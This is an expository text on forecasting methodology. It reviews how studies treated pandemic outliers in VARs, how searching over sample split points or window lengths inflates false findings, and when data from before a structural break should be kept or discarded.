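Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, tried the simpler treatment of ending the estimation sample before the pandemic. They estimated their existing VAR of eleven monthly and quarterly US series on data from 1964 to January 2020. They published new forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, so they could not adjust the model with hindsight.

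The model's first forecasts were poor. In April 2020, it predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8 percent in the second quarter, but GDP fell by 9.4 percent. In May, it predicted that GDP would remain 15 to 20 percent below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13 percent. Instead, GDP returned to its level of late 2019 and unemployment fell below 6 percent.

The May forecast failed even though Schorfheide and Song had estimated the coefficients without pandemic data. It still started from the April figures, and the coefficients implied that the effects of such a shock would last as long as those of earlier shocks. Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, who could use their own judgment, expected a much faster recovery and were more accurate. A larger error variance would not have solved the problem either, because it changes the assumed size of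 the shock but not how long its effects last.

Including the pandemic data in the estimation sample made the May forecast even worse. The central forecast for GDP at the end of 2020 was then more than 40 percent below its December 2019 level, compared with about 20 percent when the sample ended in January.

From July 2020 onwards, the model was about as accurate as the survey, and for GDP it was more accurate. Both missed the rise in inflation in 2021. Schorfheide and Song then compared four treatments for forecasts made in January and July 2021. The central forecasts were similar, but the margins of uncertainty differed:

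| Estimation method | Width of the margins |
|---|---|
| Data up to January 2020 only | Narrowest |
| March to June 2020 dropped | Slightly wider |
| All data, treated alike | Wider |
| Lenza and Primiceri's larger variance | Widest by far |

By 2021, the data contained information about ρ, but the estimated variance still declined so slowly that Schorfheide and Song considered the resulting margins for GDP unreasonably wide. They recommend dropping March to June 2020 and using all later data. The version published in 2024 still describes excluding a few extreme months as a promising way to estimate such models.

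This is limited evidence that the narrower margins are right. Schorfheide and Song judged them by looking at plots, because they had only seventeen monthly forecasts, all from one recovery. One outcome in ten should fall outside a 90 percent margin, but nobody can check that with so few overlapping forecasts. At least one of their margins was too narrow, because unemployment fell faster than the 90 percent margin around their July 2020 forecast allowed.

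### Estimating which months are extreme

Lenza and Primiceri chose the unusual months themselves, as did Schorfheide and Song. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) instead estimates which months are unusual, using 16 monthly US series from March 1959 to March 2021. In the preferred model, the error variance of each series can drift slowly, and in any month there is a small chance that the standard deviation jumps to between 2 and 20 times its usual value for that month only. The model also allows for smaller, more frequent temporary jumps.

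Point forecasts depended mainly on whether the variance could change at all. With data up to April 2020, a model with constant variance predicted that employment would fall at an absurd annual rate of 136 percent in May. A model with only slow changes in variance predicted a fall of 17.8 percent, and the preferred model predicted a fall of 20.1 percent. Employment actually rose in May, so no model forecast the turning point.

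The models' predictions of how long the high uncertainty would last differed much more. The next table gives the estimated volatility of the forecast errors for job growth. Before the pandemic, this volatility was below 10 in every model.

| Model | Highest total volatility in 2020 | Highest level of the lasting part |
|---|---|---|
| Slow changes only | About 60 | About 60 |
| Slow changes and temporary jumps | About 90 | About 12 |
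| Slow changes, extreme values treated as missing | About 8 | About 8 |

A model without temporary jumps treats the whole increase as lasting, so its margins were very wide. Treating extreme values as missing usually produced narrow margins. Carriero and colleagues also tried a separate dummy variable for every month from March 2020 onwards. This produced central forecasts similar to those of the preferred model, but even narrower margins.

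They compared the models by the probability each had assigned to the actual outcome one month ahead. From March 2020 to February 2021, the missing-data treatment scored about 950 log points worse than the model with only slow changes, and each log point means it gave the outcome a probability 2.7 times lower. This supports Lenza and Primiceri's warning about dropping data, but it comes from a single crisis. The models with temporary jumps fitted best over these twelve months, mainly because of March to June. Without those four months, they were about as good as the model with only slow changes.

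Including temporary jumps in the model would also have helped a little before the pandemic. For forecasts from 1975 to 2017, it barely changed the accuracy of point forecasts, but it improved a score that covers the whole range of predicted outcomes by 2 to 6 percent one year ahead and by up to 15 percent two years ahead. The largest gains were for personal income, which had the most outliers. In the calm years from 1985 to 2007, the model without jumps fitted better.

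Carriero and colleagues also checked whether the coefficients changed between January 2020 and early 2021. The estimates moved noticeably in the model with constant variance but changed little in the others, which suggests that the pandemic was a temporary shock. However, a model that gives the most extreme months almost no weight would show little change in its estimates even if the true coefficients had changed in those months. Carriero and colleagues considered the period too short for a formal test of stability.

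### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on one treatment since then, and some combine several. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) estimates the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. It treats extreme pandemic values as missing when estimating averages and trends. It then adds a common pandemic factor for 2020 and 2021 and adapts Lenza and Primiceri's larger variance to quarterly data. This lets the pandemic affect many series at once without changing the estimates for earlier decades.

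Some researchers use more flexible models for the errors. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (Shang, Wang and Woźniak, 2026) compares models for forecasting ten monetary and fiscal variables after the start of the pandemic. The most accurate model, both one quarter and one year ahead, let the error variance change over time but used a prior centred on constant variance. This prior makes the estimated variance less likely to change with every large error.

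A simpler approach is to estimate a model with and without the extreme months and report both results. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluates language models' estimates of economic indicators, using weights from a regression on past data releases. Dropping March to December 2020 removed 5.6 percent of the observations. Fifteen of the 16 coefficients kept their sign, and the main conclusions stayed the same. The excluded period is six months longer than the one Schorfheide and Song recommend, so analysts who agree on the event can still differ widely on which months to exclude.

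Extreme months also affect the evaluation sample. Schorfheide and Song recommend scoring the first months of the pandemic separately, because they expect accuracy in the following months to be a better guide to the future. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) similarly reports separate results for 1990 to 2019, 2020 to 2021 and 2022 to 2025. In the pandemic years, its proposed method did worse than its competitors at most horizons but was the most accurate twelve months ahead. From 2022, it was about as accurate as the others.

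## What happens when the start of the evaluation period is chosen after seeing the data?

Moving the start of the evaluation period can change which of two models looks better, as can leaving out a few extreme months. Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing the start date. Some estimate their models on the first 20 years of data and evaluate forecasts on the rest, while others reserve the last 10 or 20 years for evaluation. A textbook by Stock and Watson advises picking a date near the end of the sample. An analyst can try every possible date in a few seconds and report the best result.

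Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, worked out how often such a search finds predictability where none exists. (This is Peter Hansen, not the Bruce Hansen of earlier sections.)

### One test at many split points

They compare a benchmark regression with a larger model that adds one or more predictors, and estimate both on an expanding window. The test statistic is

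T = (benchmark's total squared error − larger model's total squared error) / error variance

where both totals cover the evaluation sample. The null hypothesis is that the true coefficients on the extra predictors are zero. Critical values that McCracken published in 2007 give this test the right size if the analyst fixes one split point in advance.

Hansen and Timmermann simulated 10,000 histories in which the extra predictors were worthless. In each history, they ran the test at every split point from 10 to 90 percent of the way through the sample. The table shows how often at least one split point produced a rejection.

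| Extra predictors | Nominal 10% test | Nominal 5% test | Nominal 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 15% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 31% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 38% | 22% | 5.5% |

With one worthless predictor, searching over all these split points raises the chance of a false positive about as much as running three independent tests at the 5 percent level and reporting the best result. With five worthless predictors, it is like running five such tests. Neighbouring split points share most of their forecasts, which limits the increase.

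To correct for the search, Hansen and Timmermann treat the smallest p-value as a test statistic. With one worthless predictor, the smallest p-value falls below 1.3 percent in 5 percent of simulated histories. An analyst who has searched therefore needs a p-value below 1.3 percent to claim significance at the 5 percent level, and below 2.9 percent at the 10 percent level.

With two extra predictors, the smallest p-value must be below 1.1 percent to be significant at the 5 percent level. Hansen and Timmermann give a threshold of 0.1 percent for three or more, but this seems inconsistent with their own rejection rates. With five predictors, the smallest p-value is below 1 percent in 5.5 percent of histories, so the threshold should be only slightly below 1 percent.

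### A formula for the critical value

McCracken had to simulate his critical values, but Hansen and Timmermann found a much simpler expression. Let ρ be the share of the data before the split point. If the error variance is constant and the sample is large, each worthless predictor contributes to T an independent amount distributed as

√(1−ρ) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + log ρ

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables and log is the natural logarithm. The first term is luck and averages zero. The second is negative and measures the cost of estimating a useless coefficient. When the analyst estimates a coefficient from t observations, the estimation error adds about 1/t of the error variance to the expected squared forecast error. Adding up 1/t from the split point to the end of the sample gives about −log ρ.

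With two extra predictors, the luck terms add up to a variable with a Laplace distribution, which has a simple formula for its tail. For any x above 2 log ρ,

probability that T exceeds x = ½ exp[−(x − 2 log ρ) / (2√(1−ρ))]

Setting this probability equal to the test level α and solving for x gives

critical value = 2[log ρ − √(1−ρ) log(2α)]

At the 5 percent level, log(2α) is −2.303. If the split point is halfway through the sample, the critical value is 2(−0.693 + 0.707 × 2.303), or 1.87. If 90 percent of the data come before the split point, it is 2(−0.105 + 0.316 × 2.303), or 1.25. The last column of the table assumes 100 observations.

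| Share of data before the split | Average T if both predictors are worthless | 5% critical value | Required advantage per forecast, as a share of the error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4.61 | −0.24 | −0.3% |
| 50% | −1.39 | 1.87 | 3.7% |
| 90% | −0.21 | 1.25 | 12.5% |

The first critical value is negative, so the larger model can pass the test even if it forecasts slightly worse than the benchmark. Two worthless predictors would on average have increased its loss by 4.61 error variances, so an increase of only 0.2 is evidence that the predictors' true coefficients are not zero. The benchmark would still have given a central bank better forecasts.

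The same value of T can also be significant at one split point and not at another. A T of 1.5 has a p-value of 6.5 percent when the split is halfway through the sample and 3.3 percent when it is at 90 percent. Hansen and Timmermann therefore search for the smallest p-value rather than the largest T. If the error variance changes over time, the formula no longer holds exactly, and the analyst has to estimate a separate weight for each predictor's contribution.

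### Why late splits mislead and early splits have more power

A later result makes it easier to see how the split point matters. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, proved that in large samples, with constant error variance,

T ≈ W from all data − W from data before the split + (number of extra predictors) × log ρ

Here W is the Wald statistic for the hypothesis that the extra coefficients are zero. For a single extra coefficient, W is the square of the usual t-statistic. In simulated samples of 200 observations, the correlation between the two sides of the equation was between 0.93 and 0.98.

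W cannot be negative, so with an early split T can be large only if the W from all the data is large. Tests with early splits all share that W, so they tend to reject together, and trying more of them adds little to the chance of a false rejection. With a late split, the two Ws mostly cancel and T depends on the last few observations. Moving the split from 80 to 90 percent of the sample discards half of these observations, which creates another chance of a false rejection.

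In Hansen and Timmermann's simulations with a worthless predictor, the smallest p-value came most often from a split 80 to 90 percent of the way through the sample. Searching this range alone raised the rejection rate of a 5 percent test to more than 10 percent. When the predictor had a strong true effect, the smallest p-value very rarely came from such a late split. Analysts who follow Stock and Watson's advice to pick a date near the end are therefore choosing from the part of the sample where searching does the most harm.

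Late splits also reduce power. If the extra predictors matter, W grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations, but T includes only the growth after the split. Hansen and Timmermann show that the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of observations times √(1−ρ). The square root is 0.87 if a quarter of the data come before the split and 0.50, or 42 percent lower, if three quarters do. An analyst with 100 years of data who splits after 75 has about as much power as one with 58 years who splits a quarter of the way through.

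They warn against concluding that the split should come as early as possible, because the first forecasts need enough data for sensible estimates. Their results assume that the coefficients never change. If a break does change them, an early split means that many of the evaluated forecasts come from a relationship that may no longer hold.

### Share returns and inflation

Hansen and Timmermann applied their correction to monthly returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1926 to 2010. They used the historical mean as the benchmark and tried every month from July 1934 to May 2002 as the start of the evaluation sample.

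For a model that added the default yield spread, start dates from the early 1950s to the early 1970s consistently gave p-values below 5 to 10 percent, but earlier and later dates gave no significant result. Two honest analysts who started their evaluation samples in 1960 and 1980 could therefore have published opposite conclusions. The smallest p-value was 3.4 percent, which is not significant even at the 10 percent level after correcting for the search over start dates.

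Another model used the past year's dividends divided by the current share price. Its smallest p-value was below 0.1 percent, so it passed the corrected test easily. The evidence was strongest for evaluation samples that began in the mid-1930s or from the late 1990s onwards.

The benchmark model predicted monthly US inflation from the last two inflation rates, and the larger model added four common factors from 131 economic series covering 1960 to 2007. The p-value was close to 1 for the earliest start dates, but it fell sharply for start dates after the Federal Reserve changed its policy in 1979 and was below 10 percent for those between 1980 and 1982. An analyst could easily have cited the policy change to justify starting in 1980, and might then have concluded that the factors improved the forecasts.

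Hansen and Timmermann give the smallest p-value as 2.3 percent in one place and 1.8 percent in another, but neither is significant at the 5 percent level after the correction. They then discarded all data before 1983 in case the policy change had been a structural break. The smallest p-value in the remaining data was 3.5 percent, which is not significant even at the 10 percent level after the correction.

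### Searching over window lengths

With an expanding window, the length of the first estimation sample determines the split point. With a rolling window, searching over window lengths also changes every forecast. Exchange rate studies have used rolling and other estimation windows from less than 8 years to 26 years long, and most report results for only one length.

Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, point out that the choice of window length can mislead in two ways. A researcher who tries many lengths and reports the best result will too often find predictability that isn't there, while one who tries a single arbitrary length may miss real predictability, for instance because the window was too long for the forecasts to adapt after a break.

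Rossi and Inoue (2012) compute a standard test statistic for every window length between 15 and 85 percent of the sample, and then use either the largest value or the average. Each has its own critical values, which account for having tried many window lengths. The largest value is better suited to detecting a model that works at only a few window lengths, and the average to detecting one with a moderate advantage at most of them. They recommend always using 15 and 85 percent as the limits, so that researchers don't search over the range as well.

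Rossi and Inoue's approach covers rolling, expanding and fixed estimation samples, as well as non-nested models. When they applied it to exchange rates, they found much stronger evidence than earlier studies that economic models beat a random walk. Several models did better with short windows, which they think may reflect unstable relationships. Searching across window lengths can therefore uncover predictability that a single length would have missed, even though correcting for the search raises the critical value.

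### Twenty-one predictors at every split point

An analyst can also report the result for every split point, so that readers can see how much the choice matters. *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference* (Kolev and Karapandza, 2017) does this for 21 predictors of the equity premium, 15 from Welch and Goyal's study and six based on investor sentiment. The monthly data run from 1926 to 2010, though some predictors cover shorter periods. The split points range from 5 to 95 percent of each sample.

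The Treasury bill rate beat the historical mean in evaluation samples that began before the early 1970s and in none that began later. For start dates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, only two of the 21 predictors were of any use. These start dates do not show when a predictor stopped working, because every evaluation sample continues to the end of the data. A predictor that did well only in 1974 could look good for many start dates before then and for none afterwards.

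Kolev and Karapandza also computed the average and the largest test statistic across all split points, using the version of the test that does not penalise errors in the estimated coefficients. To obtain p-values, they used a bootstrap like the one for break tests and simulated 9,999 histories in which the predictor has no effect on returns. They kept the predictor's dependence on its previous value, and drew its errors and the return errors in pairs from the same month to keep them correlated.

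The table gives p-values for five of the predictors. The full-sample column comes from an ordinary regression on all the data, corrected for bias.

| Predictor | Full-sample test | Average over splits | Largest over splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 10.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Equity share in new issues | 0.5% | 2.9% | 9.3% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 0.9% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Treasury bill rate | 3.9% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
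| Net equity expansion | 2.1% | 46.6% | 32.6% |

Four of the 21 predictors were significant at the 5 percent level in the average test and two in the largest-value test. If all 21 were worthless, about one would be significant in each test by chance. Kolev and Karapandza therefore also tested all the predictors jointly. The average across predictors and split points had a p-value of 0.03 percent, but the largest value had a p-value of 16 percent. This is evidence that some predictors helped, but it does not establish that the most successful one did.

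They needed their own bootstrap because published critical values can be badly wrong for such data. In simulations based on the dividend-price ratio, with 1,200 months and no predictability, Rossi and Inoue's average test rejected 9.8 percent of the time and their largest-value test 13.3 percent, against an intended size of 5 percent.

The dividend-price ratio changes slowly. An unexpected rise in share prices also raises returns and lowers the ratio at the same time, so the errors in the equations for returns and the ratio have a correlation of −0.98. In a finite sample, these two properties together bias the estimated effect of the ratio on returns upwards, so a ratio with no predictive power tends to look useful. Kolev and Karapandza argue that Hansen and Timmermann's test must have the same fault, although they did not simulate it.

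The two studies' results for this ratio are consistent with that argument. The ratio remained significant at the 1 percent level after Hansen and Timmermann's correction, while the bootstrap for the largest statistic gives a p-value of 5.1 percent. The studies cover the same years but differ in their test statistics, their ranges of split points and how they measure returns, so the bias may not explain all of the difference.

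### When a whole profession does the searching

A researcher who tries only one split point may still benefit from a search by others. Hansen and Timmermann note that other researchers may already have examined many split points and influenced the choice, much as Christiano argued about break dates. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, make a similar point about predictors. If several researchers each test a different predictor and journals publish only the significant results, the published record looks as if one researcher had searched deliberately.

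Suppose many researchers study the same worthless predictor, each using a single split point, and their split points together cover the range from 10 to 90 percent. The chance that at least one of them will find a result significant at the 5 percent level is 15 percent, even though no researcher has done anything wrong.

A search over split points is easier to correct for than a search over predictors, because anyone with the data can compute the result at every split point. Readers can also compare a published p-value with the threshold of 1.3 percent, if the model adds one predictor and Hansen and Timmermann's assumptions hold.

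The correction is too strict for a researcher who fixed the split point in advance. Conventions such as always estimating on the first 20 years limit the search for a split point but don't eliminate it, because the researcher can still choose between conventions or change the year in which the data begin.

### Does holding data out waste it?

The simplest way to avoid a search over split points is not to split the sample. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Francis Diebold (2015) explains that the standard test of equal forecast accuracy, which he devised with Roberto Mariano in 1995, was meant for comparing forecasts, not the models behind them. He thinks there are simpler and more convincing ways to compare models that use the full sample.

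In a 2013 blog post, Diebold cited the equation linking T to the two Wald statistics as proof that T must have less power than a test on all the data, because it subtracts the evidence from before the split. He concluded that, at least in the setting Hansen and Timmermann studied, splitting the sample loses a lot of power and "delivers no extra benefit".

Suppose that W is 8 for two extra predictors in the full sample, which gives a p-value of 1.8 percent. If W is 4 at the middle of the sample, T with a split there is 8 − 4 − 1.39 = 2.61, and its p-value is 3 percent. If W is already 6 at that point, T is only 0.61 and its p-value is 12 percent. The total evidence is the same in both cases, but the split-sample test fails to reject the null when too much of it comes before the split.

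Inoue and Kilian reached a similar conclusion from simulations. Many predictors look significant in the full sample but then fail a split-sample test. This may only reflect the split-sample test's lower power, though researchers often take it as a sign that the full-sample result was spurious. Holding data out also does not prevent a search, because an analyst who dislikes the simulated forecasts can change the model and try again. When Inoue and Kilian corrected both kinds of test for a search over predictors, the full-sample test still had more power if the direction of the effect was known, but neither kind was always more powerful if it was not.

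Structural breaks are not necessarily a reason to split the sample either. Inoue and Kilian cite Clark and McCracken's finding that if a predictor works in only part of the record, a full-sample test will still detect it in a large enough sample, while a split-sample test may miss it. The exception is an effect that reverses exactly halfway through, so that the two halves cancel, which Inoue and Kilian consider a curiosity.

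However, a predictor that worked until 1970 can pass a full-sample test and still be useless to a forecaster today. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Comment*, defend simulated forecasts partly because they can show when a method worked and when it failed. They also point out that such forecasts reflect the accuracy lost by estimating coefficients from limited data. Diebold's objection is therefore strong for tests of whether a coefficient is zero in a stable relationship, but much weaker for judging whether a method would have produced good forecasts.

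Their other defence is that trying many models is less likely to produce a false success in simulated forecasts than within the estimation sample. In one of their simulations, a researcher has 50 observations and 20 worthless predictors, and considers models that contain exactly four of them. The researcher must try all 4,845 such models to have a 5 percent chance of beating the benchmark by a certain margin on new data. A single model has the same chance within the estimation sample, because least squares fits some of the noise. With 25 candidate predictors, the chance of success within the estimation sample exceeds 70 percent.

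This protection exists because estimation errors normally worsen larger models' forecasts of new data. Hansen and Timmermann acknowledge that the protection weakens if the test adjusts for this loss of accuracy. The critical values for T include such an adjustment, which is why one of them is negative. An analyst who uses them to test for zero coefficients loses power and much of the protection against a search over models.

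Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting full-sample and simulated results together, because good forecasts from a model that fits the full sample poorly are more likely to be due to luck. Suppose that W for two extra predictors is 3 in the full sample, with a p-value of 22 percent, and was 1 after the first 90 percent of the data. T is then 3 − 1 − 0.21 = 1.79, with a p-value of 2 percent at this split point. An analyst who reported only this late split would present the two predictors as significant, even though the full sample contains little evidence for them.

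## If there was a break, should the earlier data be thrown away?

Besides the split point, an analyst has to choose how far back the estimation sample goes. If the series has a break, the natural choice is to use only the data after it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that this can make forecasts less accurate, even if the break is real and the analyst knows its date. After a small break, the lower variance from keeping old data can be worth more than the bias costs. (A journal published the paper in 2007.)

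### A shift in the mean

Suppose the mean of a series shifts by δ at a known date, with n₁ observations before the break and n₂ after it. The errors have variance σ², and the forecast is an average of past values. The random error in next year's outcome adds σ² to the MSFE of every forecast, so their MSFEs differ only because of the error in estimating the mean.

If the analyst averages only the post-break data, that addition is σ²/n₂. If the analyst averages everything, a share n₁/(n₁ + n₂) of the data has the wrong mean, so

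added MSFE = [n₁/(n₁ + n₂)]² × δ² + σ²/(n₁ + n₂)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Using all the data reduces the variance by σ²n₁/[n₂(n₁ + n₂)]. The squared bias is smaller than this saving if

δ² < σ²(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂)

With 80 observations before the break, 20 after it and σ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.0625, so the threshold is δ = 0.25. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, this is a shift of half a percentage point. At the threshold, each method adds 0.05 to the MSFE. For the post-break average this is all variance, while for the full average it is 0.04 in squared bias and 0.01 in variance.

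The analyst can do better by keeping some of the old data. The best share of old observations in the window is σ²/(2n₂δ²), unless that exceeds their share in the full sample, in which case the full sample is best. When δ is 0.25, the best share is 40 percent, or about 13 old observations alongside the 20 new ones, and the added MSFE falls to 0.04. When δ is 0.5, it is best to keep only about 2 old observations.

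A window gives each old observation either full weight or none. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, worked out the best weights without this restriction. After a single shift in the mean, all old observations should get one weight and all new ones another. When δ is 0.25, these weights are 0.005 and 0.03. The old data then get 40 percent of the total weight, as in the best window, so the bias is the same. Spreading that 40 percent over 80 observations instead of 13 lowers the variance, which reduces the added MSFE to 0.03.

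| Shift in the mean (δ) | All 100 observations | Last 20 only | Best window (old observations kept) | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.050 | 0.016 (80) | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.040 (13) | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.048 (2) | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.050 | 0.050 (1) | 0.048 |

These gains are small compared with the error variance of 1. Even at the threshold, the best weights lower the total MSFE only from 1.05 to 1.03. Compared with keeping all the old data, dropping it raises the MSFE by at most 0.04, and lowers it by 0.60 when δ is 1. A cautious forecaster with 20 post-break observations and a single mean to estimate could reasonably drop the old data. The case for keeping some of it is stronger with five post-break observations, because the estimation error in their average adds 0.20 to the MSFE, or with ten coefficients to estimate instead of one.

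### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes one break with a known date and size, uncorrelated errors with a constant variance, and no further break before the forecast period. In the regression version, the predictor must also be unrelated to the errors at every date. That excludes models that forecast a series from its own past values, so Pesaran and Timmermann used simulations for those.

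It is odd to assume that the size of the shift is known, because an analyst who also knew its direction could add the shift to the old observations and average all 100, which would add only 0.01 to the MSFE. Adding an *estimated* shift does not help, because the full average then equals the post-break average. The formula is therefore most useful to someone who knows only roughly how large the shift was.

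If the error variance also changes at the break, the best window can be quite different. Suppose δ is 0.25 and the variance was three times as large before the break, roughly as in the Great Moderation. The best window contains no old data at all, and its added MSFE is 0.05. The best weights still use the old observations, giving each an eighth of the weight of a new one, and reduce the added MSFE to 0.033. If the variance rises at the break, old observations are less noisy than new ones, and the analyst should keep more of them.

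With two breaks, the most recent data may not be what should get the highest weight. Pesaran and colleagues give an example with 100 observations. The mean was half a standard deviation below its current level for the first 30 and 1.5 standard deviations above it for the next 30. Each of the oldest observations gets a weight of 0.0136, each of the middle ones 0.0046 and each of the latest 40 0.0113. The oldest observations are too low and the middle ones too high, so with these weights their biases almost cancel. The added MSFE is 0.011, compared with 0.025 from using only the latest 40 observations. However, the biases cancel this well only if the analyst knows the sizes of both shifts.

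### Choosing a window when the date is uncertain

Pesaran and Timmermann also compared methods for an analyst who has to estimate the break or do without an estimate:

- Estimate the break date and drop everything before it.
- Estimate the size of the break as well, and use both estimates to calculate how many old observations to keep. They call this the trade-off method.
- Set aside the last quarter of the sample, forecast it from every possible starting date, and choose the date with the lowest MSFE. This is cross-validation, and it does not require a break date.
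- Make a forecast from every possible starting date and average them all, again without a break date.

In their simulations, the model forecast a series from its own last value and a predictor. The table shows results for 100 observations with a break after the 75th. Each figure is the MSFE divided by the MSFE of a forecast that uses all the data, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Change at the break | Post-break data, true date | Post-break data, estimated date | Trade-off | Cross-validation | Average of all windows |
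|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Predictor's coefficient rises from 1 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Predictor's coefficient rises from 1 to 2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation of errors rises from 1 to 4 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

After the larger change in the coefficient, the break is easy to date, and dropping the old data works best. Averaging over all windows is better after the smaller change. Cross-validation does poorly after a large, late break because it needs 25 observations for scoring and at least 10 for estimation, so its window has to start by the 65th observation and includes data from before the break.

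The trade-off method applies the theory most directly, yet Pesaran and Timmermann found it generally slightly worse than dropping all the pre-break data. It relies on estimates of the date and size of the break, which are imprecise. The design of their simulations also favours cutting the sample, because every coefficient change they tried was large enough that an analyst who knew the break date would have gained by dropping the earlier data.

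Pesaran and colleagues suggest weights that don't require estimates of the break's date or size. They calculate the best weights for every possible break date and average them. In a long series, the result depends very little on the size of the break, because after any sizeable break the best weight on each old observation is close to zero. They conclude that dating a break correctly generally matters more than knowing its exact size. If every date is equally likely, the weight on observation t out of T is approximately proportional to −log(1 − t/T). With 100 observations, the 10th gets a weight of 0.1 percent, the 50th 0.7 percent, the 90th 2.3 percent and the last 4.5 percent.

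They tested these robust weights on simulated series of 100 observations whose mean shifted 10 observations before the end. The next table again shows the MSFE relative to a forecast that weights all observations equally, for shifts measured in standard deviations of the errors.

| Method | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break data, true date | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
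| Post-break data, estimated date | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Best weights, estimated date and size | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Average of all windows | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Robust weights, any date possible | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Robust weights, break in the last quarter | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

For a shift of 0.5, an analyst who estimates the break date and drops the earlier data does worse than one who ignores the break. The robust weights in the last row assume only that the break happened in the last quarter of the sample, but not in its final 2 percent. They do better than using the true date for the smallest shift, and almost as well for a shift of 1. A historian's rough date for an event may therefore be nearly as useful to a forecaster as an exact one, provided the break did happen in that period.

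Pesaran and colleagues forecast GDP from the yield curve in nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009. Forecasts that relied on estimated break dates did poorly. The robust weights gave the largest improvement over equal weights, and the improvement was statistically significant.

Other researchers have also proposed ways to keep old data without relying on it fully. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, had already proposed giving a different weight to each interval between breaks. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) presents a method that keeps a long window unless its estimate is clearly worse for the recent data than a shorter window's. In an example with 250 observations on each side of a shift in the mean, the method drops the older half only if a quarter of the squared shift exceeds a threshold.

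### Testing whether a break matters for the forecast

In the example with 80 old and 20 new observations, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/80 + 1/20), or 0.25. The threshold for δ equals this standard error for any n₁ and n₂, so using all the data is better than using only the post-break data whenever the true shift is smaller than one standard error of its estimate.

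Proof of a break is therefore not enough to justify cutting the sample there. Suppose a statistical agency changed its definitions in a known year, so the series certainly has a break, but the size of the shift is unknown. If the shift was 0.2, using all the data adds 0.036 to the MSFE, while cutting the sample adds 0.05.

A significant test result can also make a break look larger than it was. If the true shift is 0.25, a test for a break at the known date is significant in about 17 percent of samples. In those samples, the estimated shift is at least 0.49, about twice the true one. An analyst who puts that estimate into the formula for the best window will keep at most two old observations instead of 13.

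*Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) tests a different null hypothesis, that forecasts from the full sample and from the post-break data are equally accurate. If the break date is known, the 5 percent critical value for the squared t-statistic rises from 3.84 to 7.00, so the estimated shift has to exceed 2.65 standard errors instead of 1.96.

Their test also depends on the current value of the predictor. In the earlier example, the fall in β changes the growth forecast by 0.8 percentage points when the interest-rate gap is 2 points, but by only 0.04 when the gap is 0.1. An analyst could therefore reasonably drop the earlier data for one year's forecast and use the full sample for the next.

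When the date is unknown, a break has to be larger before cutting the sample improves the forecast. Boot and Pick calculate that the true shift must exceed about 3 standard errors if the break comes 15 percent of the way through the sample, 2 if it comes halfway and 1.2 if it comes at 85 percent. In the example with 80 old observations, the threshold for δ rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. An early break has to be larger partly because analysts tend to date it too late and so discard useful data. Dating a break too early does less harm, since the few old observations left in the sample may improve the forecast.

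Boot and Pick applied the test to 130 monthly US economic and financial series, using the previous ten years of data to make each forecast from July 1970 to October 2015. They allowed for a break in the constant of a model that predicts each series from its own past values, and compared their test with the usual sup-Wald test. The last column shows how much the MSFE fell when they used their test instead of the sup-Wald test to decide whether to cut the sample. It covers only forecasts for which at least one of the tests found a break.

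| Past values in the model | Samples with a break, sup-Wald | Samples with a break, Boot and Pick | Reduction in MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9% | 10.2% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |

These are percentages of ten-year estimation samples, not of series, and neighbouring samples share almost all their data. With one past value in the model, some labour-market series had a relevant break in up to 70 percent of samples, while price and share-market series had hardly any relevant breaks. After 2010, the sup-Wald test still detected many breaks that were irrelevant by Boot and Pick's test because they came too early in the ten-year samples.

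The results support what James Stock and Mark Watson suspected in 1996, that statistically significant changes in coefficients might be "only marginally significant from a forecasting perspective" (quoted in Pick's *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?*, 2017). But the last column compares two rules for cutting the sample, so it does not show that either rule beats always using the full sample.

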